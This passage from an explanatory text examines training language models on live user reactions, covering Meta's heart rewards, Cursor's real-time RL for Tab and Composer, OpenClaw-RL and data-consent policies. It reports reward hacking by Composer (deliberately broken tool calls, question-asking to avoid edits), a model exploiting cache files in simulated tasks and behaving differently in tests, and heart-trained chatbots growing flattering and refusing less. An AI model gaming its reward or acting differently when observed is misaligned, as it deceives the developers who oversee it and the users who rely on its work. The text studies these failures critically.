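| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, the share of users who come back. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. The manuscript has placeholders where a few results should be, so its finer details deserve some caution.

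Longer conversations can also be a bad sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations in an unusual group, but a reward for keeping people talking could favour both kinds of message.

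### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta's experiment used reactions to train the chatbot itself. Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, far less often than BlenderBot's users clicked its thumb buttons. This is probably in part because the heart takes more effort to find.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a reaction that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

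The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but people who already like it may both leave more hearts and return more often. The link between hearts and retention is also tiny at the scale of the later experiment, where hearts rose at most from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. If the retention analysis also measured hearts as a share of replies, that increase would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of staying.

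Since users react to so few replies, Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which ones would get a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and raised the share of replies with hearts in the data to 10%. Given a random reply with a heart and a random one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising emotional conversations, where hearts are common, rather than from telling good replies from bad ones.

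A more useful test involved ten earlier versions of Meta's model. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared the classifier's average score for its answers with the change in hearts in that version's earlier A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the true correlation is probably above 0.8.

Meta could therefore use the classifier to check a version before release and reject it if it was likely to earn fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the classifier mainly measures how positive a reply's tone is. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

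### The three-way test

Han and colleagues combined the heart classifier with two other reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the policy generated four replies and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty.

They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight given to hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

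| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Harmless requests refused | Live replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The classifier's average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, so real hearts increased roughly as predicted. Training at these weights hadn't yet led the model to write replies that scored well but earned no extra hearts, so the problems came from what hearts measure.

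Helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only differences between reward scores matter. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those differences into expected preference rates. With a drop of 0.07 points, annotators should prefer the version trained without hearts about 52% of the time, and with a drop of 0.25 points, about 56%.

### How many prompts a rare reaction needs

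A million prompts at a heart rate of 0.1% produce about 1,000 hearts, and at 0.128% they produce 1,280. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Han and colleagues divide it by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_t - \hat p_c}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\cdot \frac{2}{N}}} = \frac{0.00128 - 0.00100}{\sqrt{0.00114 \times 0.99886 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}}} \approx \frac{0.000280}{0.0000477} \approx 5.9$$

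Here $\hat p_t$ and $\hat p_c$ are the heart rates with and without heart training, $\hat p$ is their average, and $N$ is the number of prompts per version. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur about four times in a billion. For the version with the lower weight, $z$ is 2.1 and the corresponding probability is 3.4%. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%.

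The formula treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. Suppose each user sends ten prompts and the correlation between one user's reactions is 0.02. The variance then grows by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.02 = 1.18$, and the 9.7% result narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. The 28% result would remain significant unless the variance grew about ninefold.

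Even if the prompts were independent, a test of this size would detect a true 10% rise in hearts only about 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1.6 million prompts per version, and detecting a 5% rise as reliably takes about 6.4 million. If users reacted to 4.5% of replies, as they did with BlenderBot 3, about 35,000 prompts per version would be enough to detect the 10% rise. Hearts are therefore practical for a company of Meta's size but not for most others.

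### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The classifier learned this association, but the farewells usually appeared because the conversation was already ending. The policy can write a farewell at any point, so training made farewells more common.

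The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. In one comparison, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user mentioned a bad day, the higher-scoring reply left out the question "What's on your mind?" and offered encouragement and a list of resources instead.

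The farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, most likely a more cheerful tone. The researchers found more exclamation marks and warmer language but almost no change in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so the overall gain is weaker evidence about factual questions, much as in the earlier invented example of emotional messages.

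Han and colleagues dealt with the farewells mainly by lowering the weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three times as common as without heart training. They suggest a later version could count the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. That would still allow a goodbye at a natural ending but not reward one in reply to a greeting.

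*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an AI search service on the social platform RedNote. The service combined its rewards through a gate instead of simply adding them. In an A/B test with 10% of traffic in each group, engagement rose and users rephrased their searches less often. The comparison was with a model that had learned only from examples, so the test doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

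### Hearts and refusals

People rarely leave a heart when an assistant declines a request, even when it should decline, so the classifier sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering the training data with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference, and they left most of the data as it was. They relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias.

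Filtering may have failed because hearts are so rare. Removing the hearts that people gave to harmful answers still leaves proper refusals with almost none. Peng and colleagues could correct complaints about justified refusals in their data, but a refusal that gets no heart leaves no feedback to correct.

The safety reward doesn't seem to have removed the bias completely. Unsafe replies rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points in the two heart-trained versions, while refusals of harmless requests fell slightly. Changes this small could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 prompts, but both versions moved towards refusing less, which is the change the bias would cause.

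### What the comparison isolates

The three versions had the same starting model and training method, and users were randomly assigned to them. The heart reward therefore very probably caused the extra hearts, whereas the cause of the GPT-4o update's flattery remains uncertain. The main doubt about the heart result is that Han and colleagues compared only one training run at each weight.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Training on hearts used part of a fixed training budget, so the model may have become less helpful partly because it was trained less on helpfulness. Adding a third reward unrelated to users' reactions would show how much of the fall comes from dividing the budget.

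The test also doesn't show that users are better judges than hired raters. The version without hearts had no extra reward for tone, so a reward based on annotators' views of warmth and friendliness might have pleased users just as much. Because hearts were both the training target and the main measure of success, the result is weak evidence that the assistant served people better.

### Live experiments published in 2026

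Another Meta team was more cautious about training on reactions to the company's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the team tried predicting hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether users would continue chatting, but judged these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to wait for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up, rather than give one to a clarifying question, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions. The same habit could help explain why the versions Han and colleagues trained on hearts asked fewer questions.

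The team used trained annotators' comparisons as its main reward. It used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select replies for the model to imitate. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

The exception, version 12, shows that annotators' judgments don't prevent over-optimisation. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, this win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

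It also tested the effect of newer prompts on live users. Starting from the same checkpoint, it trained one model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another on prompts from older versions. Use per active user was 10.6% higher for the model trained on the newer prompts. This agrees with the theory about out-of-date data, although the test varied the age of the prompts, not the age of people's judgments.

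Users return much more often than they give a heart, so a company can measure retention with fewer people. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group. Its method uses frequent behaviour during conversations to train for a rarer outcome. With the new model, the share of users who returned the next day was 2.2 percentage points higher, and the share who returned within a week was 2.6 points higher, but total active time per user didn't change.

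Repeated live tests can also make progress look faster than it is. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of improving the mental health chatbot Ash by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. Each round tested several candidates for about 48 hours and kept the best. Multiplying the measured gains suggests that next-day retention rose by 29.4%, but retention across the whole product rose by only 13.7%. Each winner may have been helped by luck, and multiplying their gains compounds that error. The product-wide figure isn't from a randomised comparison, but it agrees with an estimate that corrects for the selection of winners.

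Retention doesn't show that users benefit either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the decline, because most participants didn't answer the second survey and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot for comfort. A company could get better evidence by keeping users in randomly assigned groups for several months and then surveying everyone, including those who had stopped using the product.

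## Live experiments with continuous updates from users

Meta collected reactions, trained a model on them and then tested it, so each update was a separate project. Cursor retrains its models on users' reactions and releases updated versions several times a day. It began with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, and later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks.

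### When Tab should show nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. Nearly every displayed suggestion therefore produces a reaction, whereas Meta's users rarely left a heart. This avoids most of the bias from some people reacting more than others, but the reactions don't show whether a programmer who kept typing disliked the suggestion or didn't notice it.

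Unwanted suggestions interrupt people, so the system has to decide when to show nothing. Jain cites Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot used a small model as a filter. The model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used a reward to train Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

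In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. For any other threshold $t$, the company can set the rewards to $1-t$ and $-t$. The value of $p$ doesn't have to be given as an input, because training favours suggestions that earn more than zero on average.

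The choice of 25% is a judgment about how much weight to give an interruption. At 25%, three rejected suggestions cancel out one accepted suggestion. GitHub faced the same choice when it compared Copilot releases, but Cursor has to make it before training because it is built into the reward.

The simplified reward also favors trivial suggestions, a weakness GitHub found in acceptance rates. A trivial suggestion that programmers accept 90% of the time earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line suggestion that they accept half the time earns 0.25. Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

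### Why each step needs a new release

Cursor adjusts Tab's weights with a policy gradient, a method that makes actions more probable if they earned a high reward and less probable if they earned a low one:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $J(\theta)$ is its average reward. The state $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, drawn from the distribution $P$ of situations that users bring. The action $a$ is what the model does in that state, which may be to show nothing, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes that action more probable. Multiplying this term by the reward and averaging over many requests gives the direction in which to move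 the weights.

Suppose that in one kind of situation, Tab shows a suggestion 60% of the time and programmers accept 10% of those suggestions. In 100 such situations, Tab shows 60 suggestions, and programmers accept six and reject 54. The total reward is 6 × 0.75 − 54 × 0.25 = −9, so the update makes Tab less likely to show a suggestion in that kind of situation.

The formula needs on-policy data. If the update cuts the rate at which the model shows suggestions from 60% to 20%, the old data contains three times as many displayed suggestions as the new model would produce. Reusing it without correction would make the next adjustment three times too large. Reweighting could correct the proportions, but it can't supply users' reactions to edits that the old model never showed.

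Cursor releases a new checkpoint for every training step. In September 2025, each round of releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each round covered roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, which works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions in total. If Tab had only stopped showing suggestions that nobody accepted, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27%, so that change alone could account for nearly all of the reported 28% increase.

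That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that live training was necessary. GitHub's May 2025 release made a very similar tradeoff, apparently without training on acceptances. The two products started from different models, so the figures don't show which method is better. Jain also doesn't report how Cursor made its comparison or how many users it covered.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

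Composer reads and edits files, runs commands and searches a codebase until it has finished a task. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated sessions, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer's reactions are much harder to imitate. Jackson and colleagues give this as their reason for adding training on real users, which they call real-time RL. Each round has four steps:

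1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
3. It calculates and applies a change to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The whole round takes about five hours. One of the tests, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. These tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code but is described in only 390 characters. In two versions of the public benchmark SWE-bench, the median task requires changes to 7 to 10 lines.

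Live users therefore provide the training signal, and in-house work provides part of the check before release. This is better than OpenAI's arrangement in April 2025, which relied on user approval for both training and the release check.

Cursor also ran an A/B test of live training on an earlier model, Composer 1.5. The share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. If 10% of conversations had originally contained a dissatisfied follow-up, a test would need about 140,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative fall of 3.13%. Cursor probably has enough traffic for that, but readers can't confirm that the test was that large.

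The figures also don't show how often Composer made edits. A model that attempts only safe edits can have a larger share of them kept while doing less work, and Composer at one point learned to avoid risky edits.

### Why simulation comes first

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Cursor teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation, then refines it with real users.

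Live training also gets less information from each task. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training algorithm can compare each attempt with the average. A success (scored 1) is 0.8 above average on a task the model solves 20% of the time, but only 0.1 above average on one it solves 90% of the time. A live user gives the model one attempt, so the reward partly reflects how hard the task is, as a single thumbs-up does. Cursor compensates with very large batches.

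Waiting for new user reactions also leaves expensive processors idle. In simulated training, Cursor keeps them running by accepting attempts from a slightly older version of the model. In the live loop it uses only data from the current model, which makes each step slower but lowers the risk of over-optimisation.

Mistakes cost more too. A strange answer in simulation wastes some computing time, but a strange answer in the product wastes a customer's.

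### Two ways to avoid a bad score

During live training, Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. Both resemble Tab's option of showing nothing, but Cursor did not intend them.

One involved tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, and success earns 1 while failure earns −1. A genuine attempt is then worth −0.4 on average, while an invalid call is worth 0 because Cursor discards the example. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less probable. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, invalid calls can become more probable without earning a reward.

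Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company found the problem.

The other involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by not writing any code. It started asking questions when an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't explain, asking more never became a disadvantage. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had let training continue. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the share.

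Meta's assistants trained on heart reactions, by contrast, asked fewer questions. Whether training on users produces too many questions or too few seems to depend on what the developer measures, and may have little to do with how many questions users need.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to sustain. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempt alerts developers to a problem they need to fix.

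The two hacks support the first half of this argument better than the second. Users' irritation could not correct the broken tool calls, because Cursor discarded those conversations before calculating a reward. The model kept asking clarifying questions because the reward penalised bad edits but not missing ones. In both cases, users' displeasure would have helped only if it had affected the reward. Cursor says it caught the decline in editing through its own monitoring, and it doesn't say that users' complaints led it to either problem.

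Jackson and colleagues also say that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools. While training the earlier Composer 2, staff noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using no tools except the terminal, and they sometimes added rewards to correct such habits.

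Cursor's claim still has some merit. A real customer's project usually has no deleted answer for the model to recover, and Cassano reports that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production. Live training removes the incentive to learn such tricks. Users also notice when an assistant keeps asking questions and never writes any code, even if the reward doesn't penalise it. But they are much less likely to notice a security flaw in code that appears to work, so an edit with such a flaw can stay in the codebase and count as a success.

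To test the claim properly, Cursor would have to report how long each hack lasted in live training and in simulation, and who found it. It has published two examples from live training, which is too few to estimate how long hacks usually last or who usually finds them.

### An agent that learns from each reply

Cursor pools the reactions of many customers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *OpenClaw-RL*, a system that can adapt a personal agent to one person or a few. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own device and sends requests to a model on a server. The system uses the user's next message, or the result of a command, as feedback on the agent's last action.

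A judge model reads the agent's action and what followed, and votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. If the user corrected the agent, for example by writing "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns the correction into a short hint. The system then trains the agent word by word, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, but with the hint in place of the user's own message.

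Because the hint is written separately, the system can produce several hints and choose the one that least changes the model's likely next words. The system also caps the effect of any single word. In a separate test on tasks with tools, responses grew longer during training. By the end, a fifth of responses exceeded the length limit with this cap, and half did without it.

In the main experiment, a language model simulated three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly remarks. None of them stated a preference in the opening message. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to suit the user three times in a row. They also tested Mem0 and Cognee, which keep information from earlier sessions and supply it to the model without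 changing its weights.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, retraining the model was no faster than keeping notes. Notes take up space in every prompt, but a user can read and delete them, which is much harder to do with a change to the weights. Retraining had an advantage only when the three users shared a model, but their wishes were compatible because each user had a different kind of task. If one user had wanted long answers and another had wanted short answers to the same question, sharing weights could have slowed learning or made the agent worse for one of them.

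The preferences were also simple enough to check by counting tokens or looking for certain phrases. Real users often give vaguer feedback and change their minds. A separate problem is that, in the student's case, the agent learned to help someone hide their use of AI from a teacher. A system that adapts to whatever its user rewards will learn to do this as readily as it learns to write friendly comments.

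It isn't clear how much the rewards and the hints each contribute. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports results from the first version, which used a different score between 0 and 1. After eight training steps, the combined method raised the student's score from 0.17 to 0.76 and the teacher's from 0.22 to 0.90. For the student, hints alone reached 0.25 after eight steps and 0.72 after 16. In the later version, hints alone were by far the slowest method.

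### Later models and other companies

Composer 2.5 uses a similar technique, but Cursor writes the hints itself. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a list of the available tools at that point and trains the model to act more as it would have with the list. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. The announcement gives no results from live users, so Cursor's main published evidence that live training improves an agent is still the A/B test of Composer 1.5.

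Cursor then worked with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reports that SpaceXAI released the companies' first joint model in July. According to Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop*, the training data included trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with code and tools. Training on this much recorded behaviour doesn't show that Grok 4.5 updates continuously from users' reactions.

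SpaceX later acquired Cursor and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. The product still offers models from other companies. Users' reactions to those models are off-policy for Grok or Composer, so only part of the product's traffic can supply the fresh data the live loop needs.

Few other companies have published anything comparable. The closest examples are OpenAI's GPT-5 router and Tencent's code-completion model. Jain wrote in 2025 that most providers used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months. Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks both recommend that companies with heavily used AI products train models on their own usage data. Fireworks sells the infrastructure for this, so it stands to benefit if companies follow the advice.

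### Checking a model that changes every five hours

A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases about 34 a week. It can't give each one a week-long A/B test or several days with in-house testers, as GitHub does with Copilot candidates. Automatic tests can still catch a drastic failure, such as the reversed reward that once made GPT-2 write only explicit text. Small changes are harder to detect because an effect a tenth as large takes 100 times as much data to measure. If Cursor needed 140,000 conversations per version to measure its whole improvement in follow-ups, it would need 14 million to measure a step one-tenth that size.

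Small changes can also add up. If each update reduces the rate of editing by 0.5%, comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is unlikely to reveal a problem, but after a week of updates the rate has fallen by 16%. A company can guard against this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version and by plotting important behaviours over time, as Cursor did with the editing rate.

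The choice of tests matters as well. Cursor tests whether Composer refrains from editing when the user has only asked a question, but a model that was learning to avoid edits altogether would also do well on this test.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 14 software frameworks for this kind of training in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*. Thirteen could recover from an interrupted run, but only five had a mechanism for deciding whether to accept a new version, and none had one for auditing risks such as unsafe behaviour. OpenClaw-RL is built on one of the nine that had no mechanism for accepting new versions. Its own four components serve the model, host its environment, judge its actions and train it, but none of them tests an update before the user receives it.

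Going back to an old version is easy if the company has saved it. During Composer 2's training, Cursor transmitted only the differences between successive versions, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Storing every live checkpoint this way should be affordable. Choosing which one to restore is harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that each update changes the data that later updates learn from, so a fault in the feedback can spread through many versions before anyone finds it. If Cursor discovers a week-old fault, it can either discard about 34 updates, including the improvements, or correct the reward and train the fault away. In the case of the clarifying questions, Jackson and colleagues describe changing the reward and don't mention a rollback.

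Frequent updates also make results hard to reproduce. A programmer may report a bad answer from a checkpoint that Cursor has already replaced, so the company has to record which version wrote each answer. For testing, Cursor runs a fixed copy of its production software with each checkpoint, which makes the tests fairly repeatable. Training is harder to repeat, partly because computers round numbers as they add them. The same sum in a different order can give a slightly different result, and in models like Composer these differences can change which parts of the network process a word. More importantly, a company can't repeat the same afternoon of use by thousands of people with a different model. To find out what one change to the reward did, it would have to train two versions in parallel on separate random groups of users.

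### Longer tasks

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work in the background for hours and return only with a finished result. A programmer who assigns tasks one after another can judge 48 ten-minute tasks in an eight-hour day, but only two four-hour tasks. Running several agents at once would recover some of the lost feedback.

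Each judgment should be more informative, because the user sees whether the whole task succeeded, but it is also harder to learn from. A single reward for hundreds of actions gives little indication of which one caused a failure, so Composer 2.5's training adds hints at particular points.

Later feedback can correct mistakes that early feedback rewards, as it did when shoppers discovered a missing feature after their purchase. In Cursor's five-hour cycle, the reward for an edit can include only what happens in the first few hours. If the code fails the following week, Cursor has already trained many newer versions. A short cycle has one safety advantage, which is that it gives the model little direct reward for influencing users over weeks or months.

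Cassano says that Cursor is shortening the update cycle for now to make training more stable, but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer. If a task takes eight hours and Cursor updates the model every five, the user's feedback arrives after Cursor has replaced the version that started the task. Cursor can update less often so that it can wait for feedback, or keep updating and accept that the feedback is out of date.

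## Consent, privacy and the design of feedback tools

Cursor can train on a programmer's reactions only if that programmer's settings allow it, and other companies that learn from live users have similar rules about whose conversations they can train on. These rules change often, so the statements below include dates where possible.

### What five companies may train on

The table draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Meta's account of training data, and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

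| Company and date | Training on consumers' data | How to refuse | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | No training by default |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | If the user allows it | Change the privacy setting | Separate terms |
| Google, August 2026 | While "Keep Activity" is on | Turn it off, or use temporary chats | Work and school accounts may have separate terms |
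| Meta, March 2026 | Yes | None given | Not specified |
| Cursor, June 2026 | If "Privacy Mode" is off | Turn it on | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |

The main setting for opting out of training doesn't cover all user data. OpenAI has separate controls for voice recordings and for programming environments in Codex, its coding tool. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, regardless of the user's settings. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules.

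Companies also keep the data for different lengths of time. As of August 2026, Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but keeps those that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. When the Keep Activity setting is off, it keeps chats for 72 hours. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for 30 days, and turning off training doesn't delete a user's saved chats.

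Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that all consumers would have to choose whether to allow training, and that existing users had until 8 October to decide if they wanted to keep using Claude. The company keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the new terms as allowing training unless users disable the setting. Both descriptions can be accurate, because users can have a choice and still be opted in by default.

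Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists further revisions in January and July 2026, on subjects such as health data and identity checks, but no change to the training choice. In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

Martisiute (2026) writes in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* that individuals choose whether to turn on Cursor's Privacy Mode when they create an account, and admits to having allowed training by accident. With the mode off, Cursor may train on code, prompts and editing actions. ConductAtlas, which tracks policy changes, found the same wording in September 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor. But Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reported in August that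 Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing data terms for it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a concern that Cursor's engineers raised that summer, while they were developing an AI agent for SpaceX.

Turning off training doesn't necessarily stop a company from collecting data. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports tests of an earlier xAI coding tool, also called Grok Build. On a 12 GB project, the tool sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.1 GiB to xAI's storage. It uploaded whole projects even with the "Improve the model" setting turned off. The uploads stopped on 13 July 2026, after a change on xAI's servers. The tests showed that xAI had stored the code, but didn't show that xAI had trained on the code.

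### Ratings from people who have opted out

Companies can train on a conversation that a user has rated, even if that user has opted out of training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, the company may train on the entire conversation if someone who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, but first removes the link to the user's ID. Its help page, dated March 2026, makes no exception for people who have opted out.

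Google goes further and collects the last 24 hours of chats, along with uploaded files and data from connected apps, when someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback. A person who complains about a recipe in the evening could also submit that morning's questions about a medical test. Trained staff review the material, and Google may use it to improve its models.

Companies have a good reason to collect some context with feedback, because a thumbs-down is of little use without the answer it refers to. But they could collect only that answer and the question before it, or ask users for permission to collect more.

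### Customers who leave no training signal

These rules also affect what a model can learn. Business customers mostly leave no training signal, and neither do consumers who opt out, unless they press a feedback button. Then the company receives only the conversations they felt strongly enough to rate. A method that learns from follow-up messages in ordinary chats could use only those few conversations from these users.

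A company can give more weight to people who rarely react, but not to a group that never appears in the data. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's conversations come from consumers and 40% from businesses, but the training data includes only the consumers. An update raises satisfaction by 4 percentage points among consumers and lowers it by 8 among businesses. The training data shows a gain of 4 points, but the average change across all conversations is a loss of 0.8 points (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8). The company could not detect this loss by reweighting the consumers' ratings. It would have to hire raters to judge business tasks, or persuade some businesses to share their data.

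Organisations that use OpenAI's API, the service through which other software calls its models, can opt in to sharing feedback. Their staff then see a thumbs-down button in the test interface, which can send OpenAI the conversation up to that point. The organisations that opt in probably have less confidential work than those that don't.

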